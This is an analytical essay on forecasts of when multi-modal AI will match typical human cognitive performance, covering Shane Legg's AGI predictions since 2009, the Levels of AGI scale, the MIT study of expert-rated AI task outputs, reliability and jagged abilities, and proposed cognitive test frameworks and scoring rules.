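# Forecasts of when multi-modal AI will match typical human performance on cognitive tasks, and how reliable they are

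## What does a forecast of human-level AI within five years claim?

A forecast of human-level AI is an estimate of when machines will be able to do the mental work that people do, such as reading, looking, listening, remembering, reasoning, planning and explaining. The usual name for this kind of AI is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AI Impacts, a group that collects these forecasts, lists surveys going back to 1972. Many researchers and heads of AI companies now expect AGI within about five years, which from December 2026 means by the end of 2031.

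Shane Legg has been making a similar forecast for longer than most people. He co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and is its chief AGI scientist. His forecast is convenient to examine because he has publicly given much the same date since 2009, which makes any other changes in it fairly easy to see.

### Why these forecasts concern multi-modal systems

A multi-modal AI system takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound, video, or the clicks and keystrokes that operate a computer. A text-only system may be very good at law or algebra, but a lot of ordinary mental work never takes the form of text. For example, someone following a video call might notice that a chart on the shared screen has the wrong axis and correct it. This is cognitive work, but a text-only system can't do it because it can't process the call's sound or video.

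In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview with Hannah Fry, Legg suggested as a rule of thumb that a job is probably cognitive if a person can do it remotely through an ordinary laptop, using its keyboard, screen, camera, speaker and microphone. Text covers only the keyboard and part of the screen. In October 2023, he had told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that the field's next landmark would be models becoming "much more fully multimodal", and that people would look back on chat-only models as old-fashioned and narrow. He also noted that the benchmarks of the time were tests for language models, so they left out skills such as understanding streaming video.

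By December 2025 the leading systems could handle pictures, but some of the weaknesses Legg listed for Fry were in reasoning about them. A system asked which of two cars was bigger might ignore that one was further away, or it might miscount the lines leaving a point in a diagram. The other main weakness he described, in picking up new skills over an extended period as a new employee does, concerns learning and memory, and adding another kind of data would not obviously fix it. General ability requires handling several kinds of data, but it also requires much more.

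### What "AGI" means

Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, in a paper for a conference on nanotechnology and security. He meant systems that could be used in nearly any operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Legg did not know of that paper when he suggested the same words in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, gives this history. Legg told Fry that he had been thinking of a field of study, distinct from the usual work on programs that did only one thing, such as play poker or turn text into speech. Then people online began to ask when AGI would arrive. The term came to mean a kind of machine, which needed a definition, and Legg now thinks it was perhaps a mistake not to have supplied one.

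Legg's own definition, which he called minimal AGI in the 2025 interview, is an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He sets the bar there because a lower one would include machines that fail at things we expect of people, while a much higher one would exclude many people, whom we consider generally intelligent. His next level, full AGI, covers the whole range of human cognition, including what only a few people can do, such as inventing new theories in physics or writing great symphonies. The level above that, artificial superintelligence, has the generality of AGI and abilities far beyond any human's. Legg admits that every definition of superintelligence he has tried has had a significant problem.

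Legg counts a system as minimal AGI only if it can do everything that people can typically do. Existing systems already speak far more languages than any person, and he expects them to reach professional level and beyond in some fields while the remaining gaps close. The first system to qualify would therefore match a typical person only in its weakest areas and exceed them elsewhere. Even so, he does not think its arrival would necessarily revolutionize the world, because a system could meet the definition without the abilities of a Mozart or an Einstein.

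Others define AGI differently. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it as software that performs virtually any cognitive task as well as *any* human. A system could meet Legg's definition and fall well short of this one. Definitions differ even within Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, another of its founders, has proposed an "Einstein Test", as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Legg told Fry that when he talks to people whose dates differ from his, he often finds that they define AGI differently, and sometimes that they don't disagree with him about what will happen.

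### The five parts of a forecast

People can judge a forecast right or wrong later only if the forecaster states five things: which tasks it covers, how well the system must do them, by what date, how likely this is, and who decides whether it has happened. The definition of human-level AI covers the first two, and people tend to leave it out when they repeat a forecast.

Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), gives an example of a forecast with most of its parts missing. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". The prediction has a date but no definition. The report's makers grade their own predictions every autumn, but whoever grades this one will first have to decide what it predicted.

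Probability is the part that causes the most confusion, because a forecaster who is being careful does not believe in a single year. She spreads her belief over many. Here is an invented example, cut down to seven possible years so that the arithmetic stays simple:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
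| 2028 | 25% | 35% |
| 2029 | 15% | 50% |
| 2030 | 10% | 60% |
| 2032 | 15% | 75% |
| 2037 | 15% | 90% |
| 2046 | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2029. The mean, the average of the years weighted by their chances, is 2032. All three are valid summaries of the same belief, and a headline writer could report any of them.

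This forecaster would say there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. She gives only a 15% chance to its arriving in 2029 itself, and even the year she considers most likely has only a 25% chance of being right. If 2029 ends without AGI, that does not refute her forecast, because she gave that outcome a 50% chance too.

The mean is late because of the bottom row. If that last 10% moved from 2046 to 2096, the mean would be five years later, in 2037, but the median and mode wouldn't change. If she thought AGI might never come, there would be no mean, which is a good reason to prefer medians.

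The passage of time also changes a forecast. Suppose 2027 and 2028 go by with no AGI and no other news. The forecaster had put 35% on those years, so she now has to scale the remaining 65% up to 100%, which moves her median from 2029 to 2032. A forecaster who keeps the same median date through years without AGI has therefore changed her mind about something.

### Legg's forecast from 2009 to 2025

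The earliest detailed version comes from Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from 7 December. Legg wrote that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for the previous ten years. When he tried to write down a proper distribution, he found a mode of about 2025, a mean of 2028, and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. The mean was later than the mode because of the probability he gave to the 2030s, as with the bottom rows of the table, not because he had become more pessimistic.

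He reasoned that computing power would soon stop being the obstacle, and that the remaining problem would be finding the right algorithms. He later told Patel that he had the idea in about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. If computing power and data both grew exponentially for decades, algorithms that could exploit them would become more and more valuable, and someone would probably find such algorithms. It should then become possible during the 2020s to train a model on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and by 2023 he thought this had happened.

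In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman immediately objected to the width of the range. He pointed out that other people with comparable knowledge did not share Legg's dates, and that Legg needed to explain why they were wrong if he was to be 90% sure of an eighteen-year window. Legg answered that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he conceded that they were quite likely a biased sample. His confidence seems to me the weakest part of the 2009 forecast, because he gave less argument for it than for the central date.

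In a 2011 post, Legg left the prediction unchanged and gave it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, barring something like a nuclear war. Patel read that post back to him in 2023. A log-normal curve rises quickly to its peak and then falls slowly. Its median, measured in years from the date of the forecast, is the cube root of the product of the mode and the square of the mean. From the start of 2012, the mode is 13 years away and the mean is 16, so the median is about 15 years away, near 2027.

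In a written interview from the same period, Legg gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, again assuming no catastrophe halted progress. The blog posts gave 2028 as the mean rather than the median, a minor difference of about a year. The late end of his forecast moved much more. His 90% range in 2009 ended in 2036, but he now left a 10% chance that AGI would come after 2050. The overview *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that in 2023 he gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2037.

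People sometimes misread such distributions. An online tracker of AGI predictions, on its page *Shane Legg*, lists the 2011 forecast as incorrect because human-level AI had not arrived by 2018. But Legg had given it only a 10% chance of arriving by then.

In October 2023 he told Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and predicted that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. In December 2025 Fry asked whether he still held that forecast. He said he did, and specified that he meant minimal AGI, which he guessed was about two years away but could be one or five. He expected full AGI three to six years after that, and thought it would come within a decade.

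Legg's repeated forecast of "50% by 2028" is a little misleading. His 2011 curve put about two fifths of the probability before the end of 2025, and in December 2025 he agreed that AGI had not arrived. Scaling up the remaining probability gives roughly one chance in three of arrival by the end of 2028. To still say 50%, he must have either judged that progress since 2011 had outpaced his curve or simply kept the number. The first is quite plausible, given the progress of language models since then, but the repeated forecast doesn't show which he did.

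Google DeepMind has since become more emphatic but no more precise. When it launched an institute in September 2026 to debate the consequences of AGI, it described AGI as close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

### What Legg has fixed and what he has left open

He gives a specific date and probability only for minimal AGI, which he puts at 50% by 2028. His remark about 2029 implies that "by 2028" means by the end of 2028. For full AGI he has given an interval but no probability, and for superintelligence he has given neither. In 2011 he included an explicit proviso about wars and catastrophes, which he did not repeat in the two later interviews.

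He defines the tasks fairly clearly as everything cognitive that people can typically do, with the laptop rule as a rough boundary. That excludes plumbing, which he expects robots to take on later.

The level of ability being forecast is only partly specified. "Typically" has to refer to some group of people, and none is named in the interviews. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, but they attach no date to it. It is also uncertain whether the "roughly human level" of 2009 was the same standard as the minimal AGI of 2025. Legg gave Patel nearly the same definition in 2023, and "roughly human level" did not imply exceptional ability, which counts against the suspicion that he settled on an easier target as the date approached.

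The least settled part of the claim is who decides whether it has come true. Legg has sketched a test, a large set of tasks followed by a deliberate search for failures, but has not said who would run it or settle disputes over what people can typically do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, but doesn't name one. In 2009 Legg predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did. Until there is an agreed judge, they will be able to do so, and a company will be equally free to announce AGI early.

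## How far is acceptable work from extraordinary work?

A forecast that AI will do people's work can refer to several levels of quality. Suppose a project manager asks an AI system for a dozen slides on a software project's progress. The slides might be usable, meaning she can send them to the customer as they are. They might also be as good as an average project manager's slides, better than that, or so good that her firm copies them for years. Researchers at Google DeepMind have defined levels up to and beyond the best human work, and a group at MIT has measured how often AI systems reach the lower ones.

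### Levels defined by percentiles

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper that most people call "Levels of AGI", sorted AI systems by how well they perform and how widely. Legg was a co-author, and the cognitive framework by Burnell and colleagues is a follow-up to it. The performance scale has five levels above "no AI":

| Level | Standard | A narrow system at this level |
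|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, a voice assistant |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
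| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

To be rated at a given level, a general system must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging. These systems were already Competent at short essays and simple coding, but not at most other tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) noted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that systems from about 2024 were still only Emerging on this scale.

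The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question. To be Competent at reading Finnish, for example, a system has to read it as well as the median person who knows the language. If the comparison included all adults, a system that couldn't read Finnish at all would match the typical adult, because most adults can't read it either. The standard is demanding over most cognitive tasks, because one system has to match the median tax lawyer at tax law, the median radiologist at reading scans and the median chess player at chess, and no person comes close to doing all of that.

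Legg's minimal AGI requires less than Competent AGI in one way, since it covers only what people can typically do, but more in another, since the system must do all of those things, while a Competent system only has to manage most tasks. A system could therefore meet either standard without meeting the other, although Morris and colleagues considered Competent AGI probably the best match for several earlier definitions, including Legg's. They declined to set the share of tasks that counts as "most", but expected it to be very high and probably below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. They also proposed no benchmark that could settle whether a system qualifies.

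An Expert system does at least as well as 900 out of 1,000 tax accountants, and an Exceptional system does at least as well as 990, so ten may still be better. Among 20,000 physicists, 200 may still be better than a system at the same 99th percentile, and very few of them will ever produce an important new theory. Extraordinary work in that sense is well beyond the 99th percentile, close to the Superhuman level.

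Percentiles also rank people without showing how far apart they are. The best waiter in a city and the median one will add up a bill to the same total, so a system that matches the median on that task also matches the best. In mathematical research, the best are far better than the median. A forecaster who gives a single number of years for the gap between acceptable and extraordinary work is therefore averaging over tasks where that gap differs greatly.

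The choice of level matters even when forecasters all use the term "AGI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues matched this definition to Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent.

The scale measures breadth much more crudely than quality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues recognize only "narrow" and "general" systems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Their objection seems fair, since much of the disagreement about current systems concerns how many gaps a system can have and still count as general.

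### How often AI work is usable, average or better

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured the lower levels by asking experienced workers to rate AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The researchers, from MIT's FutureTech group, started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each job. They kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which was 62.6% of the catalogue. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks, each up to about 150 words long.

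The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks, and the team is still collecting data on the others. Workers gave more than 60,000 ratings to answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each worker had at least six months' experience in the occupation and rated five answers to the same example, without being told that AI had written them.

In one of the shorter examples, a restaurant's till has broken down and a waiter has to write three bills by hand for a table of five. Food and alcohol are taxed differently, appetizers are half price before six o'clock, and the cost of a plate of calamari is split between two of the bills. One of the longer examples, which would take a person about a week, is to design a nine-month training programme for future supervisors at a manufacturing firm.

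The workers scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a hypothetical manager would see it. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the answer is not useful, and scores of 4 to 6 mean it is useful after edits. A 7 means the answer meets the task's minimum requirements and is usable without edits. An 8 means it also matches the quality of an average worker's answer, and a 9 means it exceeds that quality. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

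Subtracting these figures from one another shows that about 10% of answers were usable but below average, 23% were average, and 27% were better than average. The other 40% needed editing or worse. A human worker with these results would be very unusual, because she would beat her average colleague more than a quarter of the time but hand in work that needed editing or worse even more often.

Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the relationship between success and the time a person would need for the task. For usable work, the formula is:

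chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(time)

The study gives the unit of time only as "time units", but the coefficients fit minutes. Its median task takes a person 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes. Entering 165 gives a success rate of 60.4%, close to the average of 60%, whereas entering 2.75 gives 71%.

For a one-hour task, the logarithm of 60 is about 1.78, so x is 1.02 − 0.48 = 0.54, and the chance of success is 63%. For an eight-hour task, the logarithm of 480 is about 2.68, so x is 1.02 − 0.72 = 0.30, and the chance is 57%. The curves for the other quality levels work the same way, but x is 0.57 − 0.26 × log₁₀(time) for average work and −0.52 − 0.21 × log₁₀(time) for better-than-average work.

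| Quality | All tasks | One-hour task | Eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable as delivered, or better (7+) | 60% | 63% | 57% |
| As good as an average worker, or better (8+) | 49.7% | 53% | 47% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27% | 29% | 25% |

Making a task eight times as long lowers the chance of usable work by only about six percentage points. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had found a much steeper decline in its own research and programming tasks, with a coefficient of −1.08, compared with −0.27 for Mertens and colleagues. Mertens and colleagues found that errors in the reported task times would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference. They think the kind of task may be a more important reason, because METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and theirs are more open-ended.

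If success rates fall steeply as tasks get longer, models soon go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding, and forecasters can sensibly ask in what year that happens. If the decline is as gentle as the MIT data suggest, success rates rise slowly on almost all tasks at once, so there is no particular year in which AI work becomes acceptable. A forecaster then needs to state a success rate as well as a quality level.

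### How many years separate the levels

The averages above include small or outdated models, such as Llama 2. Mertens and colleagues also looked separately at the best models of each quarter, which did usable work on about 60% of 90-minute tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and on more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. In the formula, x, the logarithm of the odds of success, rises by 0.411 a year for these models, so the odds grow by about half every year.

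If the trend has continued since the newest models in the study, the best systems of December 2026 should do usable work on roughly 82% of one-hour tasks and 77% of eight-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues project that success rates in 2030 will be 88–97% for usable work, 85–96% for average work and 78–91% for better-than-average work, depending mostly on task length.

The same yearly rate, 0.411, gives a rough estimate of the time between quality levels. For the median task, x is 0.42 for usable work, −0.01 for average work and −0.99 for better-than-average work. Dividing the gaps by 0.411 gives about one year between usable and average work, and 2.4 years between average and better-than-average work. On this estimate, AI will succeed at producing better-than-average work about three and a half years from now as often as it succeeds at producing usable work today.

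That calculation assumes that the gaps measured across all 41 models also hold for the best ones, and that progress is equally fast at every level of quality. The second assumption is probably a little pessimistic. By one measure, Mertens and colleagues found faster progress at higher quality. The length of tasks that models could handle at the same success rate doubled every 2.7 months for usable work, 2.4 for average work and 1.6 for better-than-average work. Their 2030 projections imply a shorter lag of roughly two to three years between usable and better-than-average work.

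Even the longer estimate covers only a small part of the distance to extraordinary work. A score of 9 means better than an average worker, so an answer at the 55th percentile gets the same score as the best answer ever written. The study has no data on how often AI work reaches the 90th or 99th percentile, and its results are not evidence for or against Legg's forecast of three to six years between minimal and full AGI.

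### What the ratings leave out

Each task in the study gave the model all the information it needed in a written description and asked for a written answer of up to 700 words. In an actual job, people spend much of their time finding that information by opening files, using other software and asking colleagues. A multi-modal system that matches a typical person must do this too, so success rates could be much higher on these tasks than in the jobs they come from. Within the study, the share of usable answers ranged from 49.8% for legal tasks to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair tasks, from which the researchers had excluded physical work.

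Only one person rated each answer, and that person had to imagine what a manager would accept. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible task times. But careful raters can still disagree about whether a training programme is good enough.

A more serious difficulty is that the workers rated no human answers, so a score of 8 reflects a worker's impression of what an average colleague would have produced. Nobody knows how often human answers to the same examples, under the same word limit, would have scored at least 7. If people reached that score 80% of the time, a system that did so equally often would already match them, and one that did so 95% of the time would be well ahead. The 60% average therefore does not mean that AI is 60% of the way to human performance.

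The projections also depend on the trend continuing. Mertens and colleagues call them an upper bound, because computing power may become too expensive to keep scaling up and progress in algorithms may be slowing. These are good reasons to expect slower progress, but the projections are an upper bound only if nothing speeds it up, which Mertens and colleagues do not argue.

### When a 90% success rate is useless

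For some purposes, a system that succeeds nine times out of ten is better than a competent employee. If someone wants ten ideas for a headline, one bad idea wastes only a second of reading. When errors do serious damage, the average success rate can be a badly misleading measure of how useful the system is.

Suppose a system saves a firm $50 of staff time on every task, and every error goes unnoticed and costs $1,000. At a 90% success rate, errors cost an average of $100 per task, so the firm loses money by using the system. It breaks even at a 95% success rate. The MIT projection for usable work in 2030, 88–97%, includes success rates both below and above that level.

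The firm could have someone check the work, but this is often slow. In the restaurant example, one AI answer applied the half-price discount to the calamari but didn't split the reduced price between the two bills that shared it, so both bills came out $3.24 too high. The bills were neatly laid out and had the right tax rates. To catch the mistake, a waiter would more or less have to redo the sum, which is the work the system was supposed to save.

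Errors also accumulate when one task depends on another. If a job has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, and an error in any step ruins the result, the whole job succeeds only 35% of the time.

On the MIT trend, high reliability is further away than high quality. Going from 90% to 99% success means raising the logarithm of the odds by 2.4, which takes nearly six years at the trend's rate of 0.411 a year. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes almost six more. The step from usable to better-than-average work takes at most about three and a half years. A forecaster who requires ordinary work that almost never fails may therefore need a later date than one who accepts better work that fails fairly often. These figures extrapolate the fitted curve far beyond the data, so they are much more useful for comparison than as predicted dates.

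Reliability depends on more than how often a system fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat unpredictable behaviour as a danger even when average performance is acceptable. It separates reliability into four dimensions, including whether a system copes when conditions change and whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail. A more capable system is not automatically better on any of them.

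The ability to recognize likely failures matters most to someone deciding whether to use a system. If a system with a 90% success rate flags the tenth of its answers most likely to be wrong, a person can redo those and use the rest safely, so the system could take over most of the job. If another system with the same success rate makes errors that look exactly like its successes, the person has to check everything, and the system might be worthless. Both would get the same score in a study like that of Mertens and colleagues.

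Nobody requires perfection of employees, so it would be unfair to require it of machines. But an employer usually learns what kinds of mistakes an employee makes and assigns her work accordingly. This is harder with a system that can do very difficult things and then fail at something easy.

### Does ordinary performance come first?

Forecasts that date typical human performance earlier than extraordinary performance assume that AI will reach them in that order. On any single task, AI can't reach the higher standard before the lower one, because work that is better than average is also usable. For the same reason, the three percentages in the MIT study had to be in descending order, however well the models performed.

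An AI system can do extraordinary work on one task before it can do acceptable work on another. AlphaGo played Go better than almost everyone and could do nothing else. Morris and colleagues expected general systems to be uneven too, reaching Expert or even Superhuman performance on some tasks while still only Competent overall. That unevenness has since become extreme. AI systems now prove major theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, yet models can still make basic blunders, as Bhatia (2026) points out in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*. Researchers call this pattern "jagged intelligence".

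A likely reason is that some tasks people find difficult are unusually well suited to machine learning. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so a system can practise on millions of them and learn whether each attempt succeeded. Nobody can check in the same way whether an employee three months into a job understands how her office works. Tasks that people find easy are often ones they have practised since childhood without noticing, and much of that practice was never written down for a model to learn from.

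Examples of everyday failures may go out of date quickly, however. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) found that the AI of its time, up to GPT-5, lacked many core abilities of a well-educated adult despite impressive benchmark results, but those systems are now more than a year old. ARC-AGI, a series of tests using unfamiliar visual puzzles, was for years a favourite example of something easy for people and hard for AI. The winning score in the competition on its second version rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

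The third version puts a system into an interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September, using the standard software that connects a model to the test. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%, though Faisal notes that this took a special test setup. A typical person needs no special setup to approach an unfamiliar game, so the result leaves some doubt about how the model would perform elsewhere. But the test is no longer a clear example of AI failing at something most people can do.

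The order matters for forecasts because minimal AGI depends on a system's weakest ordinary ability, however good its best abilities are. The following dates are invented:

| Ability | Matches ordinary performance in | Matches the best performance in |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 2024 | 2026 |
| Drafting contracts | 2025 | 2029 |
| Judging sizes and distances in pictures | 2029 | 2030 |
| Learning a new job over several months | 2030 | 2031 |

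If human cognition consisted of only these four abilities, minimal AGI would arrive in 2030, the latest date in the middle column, and full AGI in 2031, the latest date in the right-hand column. The two are only a year apart, even though drafting contracts takes four years to go from ordinary to excellent. The first extraordinary achievements come in 2026, four years before the system can do everything an ordinary person can.

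Full AGI can't come before minimal AGI, because Legg defines it to include everything that minimal AGI includes. But the definitions don't require the two to be years apart. Dates for single tasks, such as those estimated from the MIT study, don't show how long the gap will be either, because that depends on which abilities AI gains last.

One can reasonably argue that AI will need ordinary abilities before it can match the greatest human achievements. A physicist who builds a new theory over ten years has to remember what failed last spring, learn from colleagues and notice when a line of work is no longer worth pursuing. A system without these ordinary abilities might solve the hardest problems people give it and still be unable to run its own research programme. Theorem-proving shows that some extraordinary work doesn't require these abilities, but most of it may.

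If ordinary abilities arrive last, the first system to qualify as minimal AGI will already be extraordinary at many other things. Legg is right that a system could meet his definition without revolutionizing the world, but the uneven progress so far makes that less likely for the first one.

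## How could one tell that a system matches typical people?

If minimal AGI depends on a system's weakest ordinary ability, a test for it has to compare the system with people on every ordinary ability. Burnell and colleagues argue that existing tests cover only part of human cognition and make weak comparisons with people.

### Ten faculties, measured separately

Burnell and colleagues proposed a framework in March 2026 to fix both problems. Drawing on psychology and neuroscience, they divide cognition into ten faculties, of which the last two combine the other eight:

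| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information from images, sound and text |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Storing information and retrieving it later |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
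| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions in a particular field |
| Social cognition | Understanding social situations and responding appropriately |

The testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible, so that a failure shows where the weakness is. The tasks should be held out, meaning the testers keep them private so that no developer can train a system on them. They should vary in difficulty and format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it has to write its own answers.

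The testers then give people the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues limit their representative sample to adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, because many practical abilities develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. In a country where most adults left school earlier, the median member of this sample would be better educated than the median adult.

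Finally, the testers work out what percentage of these people the system beats on each faculty. The ten percentages, kept separate, make up its cognitive profile. For example, a system might beat 97% of people at reasoning, 60% at perception and 15% at learning.

It can be hard to decide which tools to allow. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. But AI companies increasingly sell models together with their tools, and a model may be impossible to separate from them. Burnell and colleagues would therefore test the whole system and give the human participants the same tools.

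So far this is a plan for a test. The paper's profiles are of three hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### What "above the median on all ten" would show

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system that beat the median person on all ten faculties would probably perform well in many real-world situations. It would also meet a standard that most people don't. Half of all people are above the median on any one faculty, and people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, and scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one in 1,024 would be.

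In another way, the standard is too easy. Each faculty score summarizes many abilities, so a system can be above the median on a faculty while lacking some of those abilities. Two of the failures that Legg described to Fry, misjudging which of two cars is bigger and miscounting the lines in a diagram, involve depth perception and visual counting. These are two of the 13 abilities that Burnell and colleagues list under visual perception. A system that failed at both could easily still score above the median on visual perception if it was excellent at the other 11.

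A good profile also wouldn't show that the system could do a particular job. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to practical work. They also say that anyone who wants to use a system for a job should test it on that job too. Speed is not one of the ten faculties, although a system that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute.

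### A fixed standard: the well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published with a large group of co-authors in October 2025, measures AI against a fixed pass mark rather than a sample of people. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten components come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow that theory.

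Each component is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. The tasks include counting the people in a picture, saying whether two made-up words rhyme, and recalling a conversation from the day before. Anyone can try them on a system and grade the results by hand. Hendrycks and his co-authors published these scores for two OpenAI models:

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
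|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores for only these two models, so the 57% is not a measure of current AI.

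The two lists of ten overlap less than one might expect. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat mathematics, general knowledge and speed as separate components. Burnell and colleagues don't, but they do list attention, metacognition and social cognition separately. Their framework would therefore be more useful for judging whether a system could get on with coworkers, once the tests for it exist.

A typical person would not score 100%, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean it is 57% of the way to matching one. The example questions include a calculus problem and one about the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. According to the paper, a perfect score represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, which is more than having a degree. Without scores from a sample of people, nobody can say how many points a typical adult would get, or how far GPT-5 was from that score.

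### Average ability or weakest ability

The total is an average, so a high score on one component can offset a low score on another. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. The paper recommends publishing the score for each component along with the total.

The same problem arises with percentiles. Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile on eight of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, but at the 30th on the other two, learning and social cognition. Its average is (8 × 99 + 2 × 30) / 10 = 85.2, so it passes if its average must exceed 50 but fails if every faculty must exceed 50.

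The better rule depends on what the result is for. Someone who wants reports written from complete instructions may never notice the two weaknesses. But if a firm takes the system on as a trainee, seven out of ten people would be better than it at learning the job and at dealing with the staff. An average can't show that a system matches people across *all* ordinary tasks, because those tasks include the trainee's job.

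There are also rules in between. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalize weaknesses. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the lowest scores, and as p falls towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. At p = 0 the formula doesn't work, and the geometric mean takes its place. The system in the example gets these results:

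| Rule | Result | Above 50? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 85 | Yes |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 78 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 68 | Yes |
| Lowest score | 30 | No |

This system passes even under the harmonic mean, which Fourati calls strongly non-compensatory. It would fail only if both weak faculties were below about the 17th percentile.

Fourati's own measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. It lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%. Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for memory storage, and the size of the drop is partly arbitrary. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. A replacement a million times smaller would have given 4%. If GPT-5 had scored three points out of ten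 for memory storage, its geometric mean would have been about 55%. Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious gap, but 24% is not a reliable measure of how serious GPT-5's gap was.

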